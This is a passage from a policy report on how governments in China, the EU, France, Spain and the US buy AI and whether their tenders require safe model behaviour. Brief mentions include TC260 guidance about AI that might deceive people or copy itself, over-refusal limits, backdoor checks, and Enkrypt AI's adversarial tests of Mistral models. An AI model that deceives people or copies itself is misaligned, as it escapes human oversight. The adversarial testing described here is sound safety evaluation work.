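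Staff can let an exchange through, hide it or substitute a stock reply. For questions about national leaders, territorial sovereignty or ethnic tensions, the supplier must provide a service that answers in the model's place. Staff can also prepare answers about sudden news events, which a second person must approve. Another part of the module tests models with questions from TC260's five groups of risks, questions about current affairs, and attempts to trick the model.

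Minhang has good reason to filter models that have passed the national test, because the test allows up to 10% of raw answers to contain a listed risk. The models Minhang names (versions of DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen) also have published weights, so a district can run them without the filters that the developers use in their public services.

So the license sets minimum political controls, and government offices add a second layer through procurement. But the tender's scoring doesn't compare the models' behavior. A bidder earns up to 12 points for supporting five popular models, and none for showing that one of them is more honest than another.

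A second district, Putuo, published a similar tender the same month, worth 18.99 million yuan. Putuo District Urban Operations Management Center's *普陀区政务大模型综合管理服务平台建设项目* (2026) calls for sensitive-word detection with word lists the district can customize, and a question-answering page with a disclaimer and user feedback. The technical requirements set precise speed targets, such as beginning answers within two seconds when up to 300 requests arrive at once. They also require tools for evaluating models but set no minimum for the accuracy of answers. Outside testers must check the software, its security and its encryption before the project ends.

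Both tenders depart from the October guidelines. Shanghai's districts rank as county-level units, so in principle they should have used models the city provides. Both districts also planned to pay in installments as the project reached agreed stages, rather than by usage.

Two districts of one rich city can't represent the whole country, and a tender shows what an office wanted but doesn't show which bidder won. Minhang's list suggests that officials expect to use DeepSeek, ERNIE and Qwen. Anyone can download these versions for free, so most of the money probably goes to the companies that supply the servers and build the platform. A purchase like this gives developers little direct reward for making their models behave better.

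Other offices say they have asked for more testing. An article on Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes how a security company tested a provincial government's assistant before its launch in 2025, using a TC260 specification for government models. The testers looked for factual errors, data leaks and answers outside the assistant's authority, and helped fix several problems. The article promotes the company's services and doesn't give the scores, so it is evidence that governments buy such tests, but not of how good the tests are.

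### The preference for domestic products

Both Shanghai tenders bar imported goods, and Minhang also rejects any bid whose main AI servers don't use Chinese AI chips. Hardware makes up 70% of Putuo's budget, so the import ban applies to most of its spending.

The tenders also apply a 2025 national rule that favors domestic products. When domestic and non-domestic products compete, officials take 20% off the domestic product's price before they score it. If both bids are 15 million yuan and price is worth 10 points, officials treat the domestic bid as 12 million, so it gets 10 points and the other gets 8. If price were worth 40 points, the gap would be 8 points instead of 2.

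The discount probably made no difference in these two tenders. The rule will eventually require a certain share of a product's components to come from China, but until the government sets those shares, anything made in China counts as domestic. The districts had already excluded imports, so every eligible product would have qualified for the discount.

The preference applies to goods, so it restricts the choice of chips much more than the origins of a model. One of Minhang's five named models is DeepSeek's retrained version of Meta's Llama, an American model. The demand for Chinese hardware can still affect which models an office uses, because engineers have to adapt a model to each type of chip. If nobody has adapted a better-behaved model to the district's chips, officials can't easily choose it.

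### Regulator, customer and funder

The Chinese state also pays to help companies meet its rules. Xuhui, another Shanghai district, set aside 1.25 million yuan to help local AI companies through filing. Xuhui District New Industrialization Promotion Office's *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025) is a call for a contractor to train these companies, advise them on their applications and test their models regularly. The district wanted every company that should file to do so. Such purchases can affect models that the government never uses, because companies need to file before they can sell to the public.

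*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI censorship platforms and sell them to smaller companies and organizations. Censorship rules give every online service a reason to buy such tools, and competition makes them cheaper and faster. Software now does much of the censoring online, but companies still employ people to make political and cultural judgments.

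The Chinese government sometimes pays for abilities that ordinary customers don't want. According to Ryan and colleagues, commercial models aren't good enough to monitor public opinion in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets. The government therefore supports developing models for this purpose.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that receives government funding, produced the report with money from the Human Rights Foundation. The report draws on procurement documents, company filings and more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers. These are good sources for what companies sell and whom they hire, but they don't show how well the products work or what share of sales goes to government offices. ASPI also chose the areas it found most revealing about political control, so its cases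 can't show how common such uses are.

Their experiment gives more direct evidence about the models. They asked Chinese and American models to explain about 200 images in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test twice. The images included photographs of the Tiananmen Square protests, with harmless pictures as a control. The Chinese models refused more often or left out sensitive details, and some refusals persisted when American companies hosted the models. Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship. OpenAI's ChatGPT also held back on some images, while Google's Gemini was the most open.

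The study's design leaves some doubt about what caused the results. The researchers couldn't test the models on servers in China, where most Chinese officials would use them. They also told each model its name and developer, which may have made the Chinese models more likely to follow Chinese rules. ASPI acknowledges that DeepSeek's small image model may simply have failed to recognize what some pictures meant.

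### Where political control and safety overlap

Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security, and the government's definition includes state security. But refusing to criticize a leader doesn't limit harm, so it isn't a safety property, even if a list of safety risks includes such criticism.

Censorship and safety requirements overlap a good deal in practice. The eight "socialist core values" risks include subversion and damage to the national image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, which developers elsewhere try to block too. A tester who checks whether a clever prompt can make a model insult Xi Jinping may find a weakness that also lets users obtain instructions for a crime. The standard also requires providers to look for backdoors, defend against malicious inputs and repeat their safety assessment after important updates, all of which would be useful even in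 a country without censorship.

The limit on over-refusal can also help ordinary users. A benefits assistant that refuses every question about ethnicity could not help people who ask about minority programs. But the limit also pushes developers to teach the model acceptable answers on political subjects, which may be less honest than an open refusal.

Political control and honesty conflict most clearly over facts that the government disputes or suppresses. Under the standard, providers should make answers fit both common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". These may differ on what happened at Tiananmen Square, though they usually match on questions like how to treat a fever. Minhang wants its substitute answers to be objective, accurate and complete, but it also decides which subjects are too sensitive for the model to handle by itself.

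Researchers at Fudan University and a state standards institute published a set of test questions for the 2024 rules. Ryan and colleagues found that the set classifies questions about planning a peaceful demonstration or lawfully criticizing policy as violations of socialist values. This is strong evidence that its creators consider these subjects risky, but it doesn't prove that a model has to refuse such questions, because the main test assesses the content of an answer and only the separate refusal test requires a refusal. A model might pass by explaining how to apply for a permit.

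The 2025 standard has little on some of the gravest dangers. In 2024 TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for people using it to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard's main requirements omit that passage, and these dangers are not among the 31 risks. Some questions about weapons could fall under terrorism or illegal content, but a provider can build a valid test without checking whether the model would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

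### The case for the rules and the case against

Chinese officials argue that safety makes wide use of AI possible. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research academy CAICT, argues that the industry can sustain its growth only if it builds safety into its development. It also warns that AI is harder to test than older technology and that companies need a common framework. For government offices, the October guidelines add that invented answers would damage the public's trust in officials.

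The argument is somewhat persuasive from a buyer's point of view. A small office can't test a model thoroughly, and American cities have struggled to get even basic performance figures from vendors. A Chinese official who chooses a filed model at least knows that it should have met numerical thresholds. The US neutrality rule gives agencies documents about bias but doesn't set a minimum score. China's system also tests for discrimination and privacy violations before the public can use a model, when the developer can still retrain it.

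Critics object that the rules mainly protect the government. Ryan and colleagues describe the filing system as a way to keep politically unacceptable models from reaching the public. They argue that it violates people's right to seek and receive information, especially when a model leaves something out and the user can't tell. They accept that automated systems in democracies have also caused serious harm, including wrongful debt collection from people on welfare, but attribute this mostly to neglect rather than intent.

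The objection is strongest on political subjects, and the useful parts of the test don't resolve it. China could keep the checks for privacy, discrimination and dangerous medical advice without penalizing criticism of the state. Because one license covers all of these, a developer can't offer the public a model that avoids dangerous medical advice but discusses politics openly. A resident who gets a scripted answer from a district's assistant can complain or try another chatbot, but every chatbot legally available has had to pass the same test.

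## What does Europe's preference for sovereign AI select for?

Public buyers in the European Union increasingly want AI that no foreign government can spy on or switch off. They ask vendors where a model runs, who controls the company that runs it and which country's laws that company must obey. A vendor can answer all of these questions well and still sell a model that gives false or dangerous answers.

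### The fears behind the preference

Storing data in Europe doesn't necessarily keep it from the US government. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can order a US-controlled company to disclose data wherever it is stored, as the law firm William Fry explains on Mondaq. In June 2025, French senators asked Microsoft France's legal director to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. The director couldn't, but said no such transfer had ever happened.

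A foreign government can also cut off a service. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

A year later, AI users lost access too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its less powerful models kept working, according to Fortune. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, but it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

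Europe also depends on very few suppliers. The European Commission estimates that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Commission also estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT.

These problems need different solutions. If a city holds its own encryption keys, a cloud company has much less readable data to hand over, but the keys won't help if the company stops the service. An American model on a European company's servers is harder to switch off remotely, though the city may still lose updates. A French supplier with no competitors would leave the city as locked in as an American one.

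### How the Commission scores sovereignty

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) turns these concerns into tender rules. Officials judge a cloud service on eight objectives, first to decide whether it is eligible and then to help decide who wins the contract.

For the gate, they give the service a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL, on each objective.

| Level | Meaning |
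|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Non-EU companies have exclusive control, under non-EU law |
| SEAL-1 | EU law applies formally but is hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends heavily on non-EU companies |
| SEAL-3 | Non-EU companies have only marginal control |
| SEAL-4 | The EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies |

The buyer sets a minimum level, and officials reject any bid that falls below it on even one objective. The remaining bids get a Sovereignty Score, which counts toward their marks for quality:

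Sovereignty Score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Two invented bids show how the gate and the score interact. Bidder A is a European cloud company, and Bidder B is a European company that runs American software. The percentages are each bidder's share of the available points.

| Objective | Weight | A's share | A's score | B's share | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
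| Strategic (ownership, financing, jobs in the EU) | 15% | 80% | 12 | 60% | 9 |
| Legal (exposure to foreign law) | 10% | 90% | 9 | 70% | 7 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 30% | 3 | 80% | 8 |
| Operational (staff, support, ease of leaving) | 15% | 80% | 12 | 60% | 9 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 50% | 10 | 40% | 8 |
| Technology (open standards and software) | 15% | 80% | 12 | 40% | 6 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 70% | 7 | 90% | 9 |
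| Environment | 5% | 60% | 3 | 80% | 4 |
| Total | 100% | | 68 | | 60 |

A has the higher score, but suppose it keeps a copy of its customers' encryption keys and so reaches only SEAL-1 on data and AI. If the minimum is SEAL-2, officials reject A and keep B. If A gives up the keys and its share on that objective rises to 80%, it meets the minimum and beats B 73 to 60.

The framework measures almost nothing about model behavior. Under "Data and AI", officials consider how far the EU controls the development, training and hosting of AI models, and whether customers can audit how the models are used. Such an audit can show who opened a file and when, but not whether the model summarized it correctly. B's score would still be 60 if it switched to a model that invented half as many facts. Switching from an American model to a European one could raise the score slightly. EU control of AI is one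 of four factors in an objective worth 10%, so it would be worth at most 2.5 points out of 100 if the factors counted equally.

The European Commission wrote the framework to buy cloud computing, so it had no particular reason to include a test for chatbots. But in *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), the Commission encourages all public and private organizations to use the framework. Buyers can add their own criteria for accuracy or safety, and an office that uses the framework to buy an AI assistant will need to write its own questions about how the assistant behaves.

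Even the answers about sovereignty are hard to check. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published after the first tender, says that relying on bidders' declarations made evaluation laborious. It concludes that SEAL-4 isn't a useful level today, because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

### The €180 million tender

The Commission first used the framework in a tender that opened in October 2025, for cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. It set the minimum at SEAL-2 and chose four winners in April 2026, according to ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement*:

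- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud
- StackIT of Germany
- Scaleway of France
- a group led by Proximus of Belgium, which includes Mistral and uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the French defense company Thales and Google Cloud

Most of the winners reached SEAL-3. The Commission defended Google's involvement by arguing that foreign technology can meet the minimum if a company operates it within a strict framework. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, calls European-branded services built on American clouds "sovereignty washing". Its members compete with those services, but the objection has some basis in the Commission's guidance. At SEAL-2, a service should keep running if a foreign supplier cuts off access to the underlying technology, but it would no longer get updates or security patches. A hospital could keep using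 such a service for weeks, but the risk of a successful cyberattack would grow with each missed patch.

The tender rewarded European companies for building clouds that depend less on foreign suppliers. Mistral was part of a winning group, but the sovereignty criteria gave it no reason to make its models more honest.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would make sovereignty checks compulsory for public buyers across the EU. Cloud services would qualify for one of four assurance levels, which resemble the SEAL levels but have their own definitions.

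| Level | Main requirements | Expected share of public-sector use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | About 70% |
| 2 | Operating staff also in the EU; foreign-controlled providers must prevent foreign access to data and keep the service running | About 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has approved the provider's home country | About 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control at all, including over how the software develops | About 1% |

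Almost every public buyer would need at least level 1. Levels 2 to 4 would apply to activities that help preserve "public order" in areas such as health, energy, policing and defense, depending on each country's risk assessment. An agency could ignore the higher levels if no adequate service existed or the cost would be disproportionate. The law firm Eubelius notes that the bill doesn't define "disproportionate", whereas another recent EU proposal presumes that costs are disproportionate when they differ by more than 25%. Losing bidders are therefore likely to challenge agencies that use the exception.

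Buyers of AI systems would also have to award points for "Union added value", which covers things like European research, technology and hardware. The bill calls this criterion "ancillary and not decisive", and its introductory text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. But a European vendor that got all 15 could be 14 points behind on price and quality and still beat a foreign vendor that got none. If the same tender gave safety 5% of the marks, or 6 points, being European could be worth two and a half times as much as a perfect safety score.

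The bill would only require public bodies to encourage the use of open standards and open-source software, although Covington's lawyers describe it as establishing an "open source first" principle. An official could encourage open source in a policy document and still buy a closed model. Public bodies would also have to use an EU catalog to share software they develop.

The bill was still a proposal on November 18, 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) last described its progress. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve it. William Fry doesn't expect approval before 2027.

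### Protectionism or the status quo?

Several European organizations support the bill. Eurosmart, a European cybersecurity industry group, welcomes it in its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) as a way to reduce strategic dependence and make the European cloud and AI industry more competitive. Some of the bill's supporters stand to win contracts under it.

The bill's American critics have commercial interests too. The technology trade group CCIA condemned the bill as discriminatory on the day it came out. CCIA argues that no major technology-producing country, including the EU itself, could meet the conditions for approval at level 3 (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). It wants the EU to replace tests of origin with technical security criteria that officials can verify.

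*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from the US think tank ICLE, develops this argument in more detail. ICLE accepts that Europe should reduce its dependence but doubts that European ownership protects a service from foreign pressure, because European companies have staff who travel, customers abroad and American chips. It would distinguish allies from adversaries and ask for customer-held encryption keys, screened staff and tested plans for switching providers.

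ICLE also points out that no rule about cloud ownership would have kept Claude Fable 5 available in Europe in June, because the US government restricted the model itself. This is a good objection to relying on the bill to prevent that kind of cut-off, but it also strengthens the case for having a European model available, since an agency using Mistral on French servers didn't need Anthropic's permission to keep working.

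In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future expect the bill to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 without an assessment of whether they needed more protection, and level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers. They warn that the framework could cap sovereignty requirements when it should set a minimum. They recommend using several suppliers by default and turning the duty to encourage open source into an "open source first" rule.

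CCIA and Open Future mostly describe different parts of the market. Levels 3 and 4 would exclude most American providers, but the Commission expects those levels to cover only about a tenth of public-sector use. For the rest, Open Future's prediction looks more accurate. That could change, since the Commission could overrule a country that chose too low a level and could later extend risk assessments to private companies in critical sectors.

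Open Future also found a gap in the bill's rules on AI training. The bill restricts foreign companies from training AI on data generated by a service, but it doesn't clearly extend this restriction to all customer data or prevent providers from training on customer data within the EU. A sovereign provider could therefore still use an agency's data in ways the agency never wanted. Open Future would require the agency's explicit permission for such use.

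### The French state's trial of Mistral

France has gone further than most countries in giving its officials a domestic AI model. In November 2025, the finance ministry agreed to help pay for a trial conducted by DINUM, the central government's digital office. Under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion*, DINUM promised a chatbot using Mistral's proprietary Medium V3 model or a later version, hosted on dedicated, SecNumCloud-certified infrastructure from the French cloud company Outscale. The ministry capped its contribution at €129,849.19.

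SecNumCloud is a French security certificate. Among other things, it requires protection against non-EU authorities accessing data without authorization under EU or national law. French agencies must use certified hosting for certain sensitive data, but not for everything, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

The trial gave 10,000 licenses to officials in six ministries from December 2025 to June 2026. They sent more than half a million messages and uploaded 150,000 documents in the first six months, according to DINUM's *L'Assistant*. That averages about 50 messages per official, or two a week.

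The evaluation, DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), comes from the government's public service reform office and outside researchers. It surveyed testers in the finance and justice ministries:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| The assistant is useful for my job | 75% |
| It saves me time | 66% |
| I would recommend it to a colleague | 65% |
| Other generative AI tools meet my needs better | 57% |
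| I use non-sovereign tools less at work because of it | 56% |

DITP also measured how well about 30 volunteers worked with and without the assistant. Each person wrote an email reply and a summary of a six-page document, using the assistant for only one of the two tasks. Two graders marked the work out of 20.

| Task | Time without | Time with | Mark without | Mark with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reply | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
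| Summary | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The improvements are modest, and DITP warns against generalizing from so few volunteers. The survey also drew about 86% of its sample from the top grade of the civil service, and only 465 people answered the finance ministry's final questionnaire, down from 1,359 at the start. People who disliked the assistant may have stopped replying.

DITP had people do the tasks with Mistral or with no AI, so the trial couldn't show whether another model would have done better. DITP also published no figures on how often the model invented facts, no test of dangerous requests and no comparison of answers about different groups of people. Yet the testers cared about reliability. Distrust of the answers was the most common obstacle to using the assistant, and 76% of respondents to the final questionnaire named errors as a risk. One manager saw no time saved,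 because managers have to check everything.

The government announced the wider rollout on June 16, 2026, four days after the US order on Claude. It would offer the assistant to about a million state employees for around €700,000, or 70 cents each (Modern Ghana, *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, 2026). The same day, Imperatrice reported that the state was barring officials from tools like ChatGPT and requiring a French model (*ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, 2026). The free-market commentator Philbert Carbon objected that the state had chosen an AI that served its staff poorly (*L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, 2026). Most testers did prefer other products, but most also found this one useful.

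The low price may not last. By October, the government was considering limits on officials' use of AI because paying by the token had pushed up its bills, according to La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026).

France's choice did improve one aspect of safety, the handling of confidential files. In DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), 55% of the officials surveyed reported using AI tools outside the official rules, which can put confidential files on servers their employer doesn't control. An approved assistant gives them a safer place for those files, but only if it is good enough that they use it. A sovereign product that falls far behind its rivals could therefore bring the problem back.

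The assistant isn't free of foreign influence either. A member of parliament noted in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale that Mistral's main investors are from outside Europe. The member also complained that the government hadn't disclosed where it would host the assistant once every public employee had access to it.

### A model built by the state

Spain has tried to reduce its dependence on private developers as well as foreign ones. In January 2025, its government presented ALIA, a family of models for Spanish, Catalan and the country's other official languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained them on a public supercomputer and published them for anyone to download. The government chose an internal chatbot for the tax agency as one of the first pilots.

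With a model like this, the tax agency can keep a copy that no supplier can withdraw, and can hire any company to run it. It can also adapt the model to Spanish tax law without asking the developer's permission. This gives the agency more independence than France got from renting a proprietary model.

However, the agency or its contractor has to do more of the safety work. The first large ALIA model was a base model, which could continue a text but hadn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. If a taxpayer asked such a model about a deadline, it might plausibly continue the question instead of answering it. Someone has to train the model further, add filters and test the result before officials can rely on it. Commercial developers spread the cost of this work over millions of customers, but a public model may have only a few agencies to pay for it.

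### Does sovereignty cost safety?

A sovereignty requirement can reduce safety by excluding the best-behaved model. If an American model makes up fewer rules about benefits than any European one, an agency that must buy European has to accept more errors. ICLE makes a similar argument about capability and notes that the strictest rules would apply in defense and intelligence, where second-best AI may be inadequate.

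Two Mistral models did badly in at least one published safety comparison. In May 2025, the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, which can read images, with hostile prompts. It reported that they were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

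Those results are a serious warning, but they are weak evidence about the assistant French officials use. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, it tested different Mistral models, and all the models in the comparison are now old. Ratios can also mislead, since a model that fails 60 times in 1,000 attempts is 60 times worse than one that fails once, but still fails only 6% of the time. For an assistant that drafts letters, how often it invents facts probably matters more than how it responds to a request for weapons instructions. Nationality is only a crude guide to safety here, as it is in GSA's preference for American models.

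Defenders of sovereignty argue that local control makes a system safer because the buyer can inspect it. An agency that runs a model on its own servers can keep one version indefinitely and repeat its tests before accepting an update. It can examine the full record of questions and answers after a complaint, add its own filters, and show an auditor what was running on the day a claimant got a wrong answer. If the vendor hosts and updates the model, the agency may not know that the model's behavior has changed.

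These advantages are real, but they come from an agency's technical and contractual rights, not from the vendor's nationality. Spain can study ALIA's weights, but France rented a proprietary model, and hosting it on French servers doesn't by itself give officials the right to examine it. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a report by French government inspectors, recommends adding contract requirements for documentation, audits, traceability and the ability to leave. An agency could negotiate many of the same rights with an American company, or run an American open-weight model itself.

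Inspection also takes people and money. Cunéo and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2025, DINUM, the ministries and the national employment agency committed a total of €53.6 million to AI across many separate projects. At least 140 AI products were in use or development across the state. Few of the teams behind them had the staff and money to examine a model in depth.

Local hosting can even remove some protections. A developer that runs its own service can watch for misuse across all its customers and block a new attack for everyone at once. A model on isolated government servers gets the fix only when someone installs it. An office that hosts its own model also needs its own filters, like Minhang's screening module.

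A government can pursue both sovereignty and safety, since a tender can require European hosting and also reject any model that fails a safety test. The EU's AI Act and model contract clauses already contain some safety requirements that a buyer could build on. But each added requirement removes bidders, and Europe has few developers of large models. If Mistral were the only bidder to meet the sovereignty requirement and it then narrowly failed the safety test, officials would have to lower one of the two standards or wait.

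## Which public buyers write safety into their contracts, and is it enforced?

The US federal government, the EU, Canada, California and a coalition of American cities and agencies have rules or templates meant to limit the harm AI does in public services. These are the best evidence against the claim that public buyers neglect safety. But many govern how an agency uses AI and let the agency decide whether to require anything of the vendor.

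### The US memo on high-impact AI

The main federal rule is OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which accompanies OMB's memo on buying AI. It applies to "high-impact" uses, where AI is the main basis for a serious decision. OMB presumes 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, decisions about benefits and screening of job applicants. An official who disagrees about a particular use must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. Having a person check the AI's output doesn't by itself exempt a use.

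Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for these uses. The examples in the table are for an imaginary model that recommends whether to approve disability claims.

| Minimum practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Test before use | Run the model on old claims and compare its recommendations with the correct decisions |
| Assess the impact | Record the expected benefits, the quality of the data and the risks to civil rights, and have an uninvolved colleague review the assessment |
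| Monitor | Check whether errors increase after an update |
| Train staff | Teach caseworkers when to distrust a recommendation |
| Keep human oversight | Make an official answerable for decisions and build in a fail-safe |
| Offer appeals | Give rejected claimants a timely review by a person |
| Collect feedback | Let claimants and caseworkers report problems |

An agency must test a model even if the vendor keeps it secret, either by questioning the model and studying the answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results. The memo also covers AI that agencies already had. They must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements.

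Agencies can avoid the practices in two ways. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, though the agency should still follow the practices where it can. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, reconfirm it every year and publish a summary.

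The memo sets no minimum accuracy or limit on bias, so each agency decides what is acceptable. It puts no duties on vendors but affects them indirectly, because an agency must stop using a model it can't get to work safely, and OMB's purchasing memo requires contract terms that let agencies keep testing. GSA's clause helps with monitoring by requiring notice within seven days of changes that weaken a model's safety. But an assistant that only drafts letters and summarizes reports is rarely high-impact, so a vendor could sell one to every agency without any of them having to follow the seven practices.

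### Who met the deadline?

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices or stop noncompliant uses. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. They reported the status of 15 named agencies but not how many had complied overall.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
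| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Reported full compliance for 90 high-impact uses; withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Reported that safeguards were in place, but hadn't finished its monitoring plans or independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information about appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Its one active high-impact use didn't yet meet all the requirements |
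| Energy | Decided that its two active high-impact uses weren't high-impact after all |
| GSA | Had stopped no uses, but didn't classify them by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Reported no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no updated list and didn't reply |

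Only Labor and the VA reported full compliance without an obvious gap in their published lists. The VA's result matters most because its 90 uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The memo therefore seems to have taken some AI out of service, although the VA may have had other reasons for withdrawing the four tools it did. Both agencies were reporting on themselves, and a completed form doesn't show how good the testing was.

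The five silent departments include some with great power over individuals. Homeland Security, for example, uses the Mobile Fortify app to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. FedScoop mentions no penalty for any agency that missed the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under President Biden. Two very different administrations kept most of the same practices, which suggests that the policy has broad support and leaves the late agencies with little excuse.

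Waivers have hardly mattered so far. The Energy Department used one to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it didn't class that tool as high-impact. Reclassifying a use as not high-impact is an easier way to avoid the requirements. The department reclassified two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot at another laboratory. The change may well have been correct, since an office assistant seldom decides anything important.

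In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's memo presumes that applicant screening is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so the classification depends heavily on what "support" means. If a model ranks 400 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications, the ranking has in practice eliminated the other 380 people, even though the manager makes the final choice.

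Human oversight also takes staff. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

### Europe's postponed duties and optional clauses

The EU's AI Act regulates both the seller and the public body that uses a "high-risk" system, such as one that decides who is eligible for benefits. The seller must manage the system's risks, make it appropriately accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. The public body must assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Each member state decides whether regulators can fine public bodies that break these rules, and how much.

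Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance. A benefits office could therefore spend years using a system that doesn't yet have to meet the Act's requirements.

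A public body can close much of this gap itself, because a contract can impose the same requirements from the day both sides sign it. In March 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated set of templates, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The high-risk version contains 14 core obligations, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. A lighter version for other AI covers similar subjects and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*, encourages suppliers to provide logs and technical documents. An agency buying an ordinary chatbot could use the lighter version, even though the Act requires little for such a purchase.

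Nobody has to use either version. The European Commission describes the high-risk template as a work in progress that doesn't reflect its official position, and it leaves full responsibility with the buyer. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, calls the changes in the update really minor and complains that the accompanying commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract.

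A city might copy a clause on risk management without stating how many errors it will tolerate. If the system then wrongly rejects 3% of claims, the vendor can argue that it managed the risk as promised. The city has to add its own error limit, a test for it and a remedy for exceeding it. It is unclear how many contracts use the clauses or how many buyers have added these details.

### What California demands

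California comes closer to making demands of the model itself. Every written state solicitation must include a fixed paragraph about generative AI, according to the California Department of General Services' *Solicitations* (2025). Bidders must disclose any generative AI they would supply, and any they would use in a way that materially affects the work. The state can disqualify a bidder that hides its AI, and it can reject a bid that presents "an unacceptable level of risk". Bidders can therefore be excluded on safety grounds, but officials have discretion over when to do so.

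California's rule was stricter in 2024, when a bidder that didn't submit a factsheet about its AI faced automatic disqualification. The California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025) records that the state abolished the factsheet, and that a bidder that doesn't disclose now only "may" be disqualified. The old rule could have excluded a good product over a missing form, but the new one makes it easier for an official to overlook a vendor's failure to disclose.

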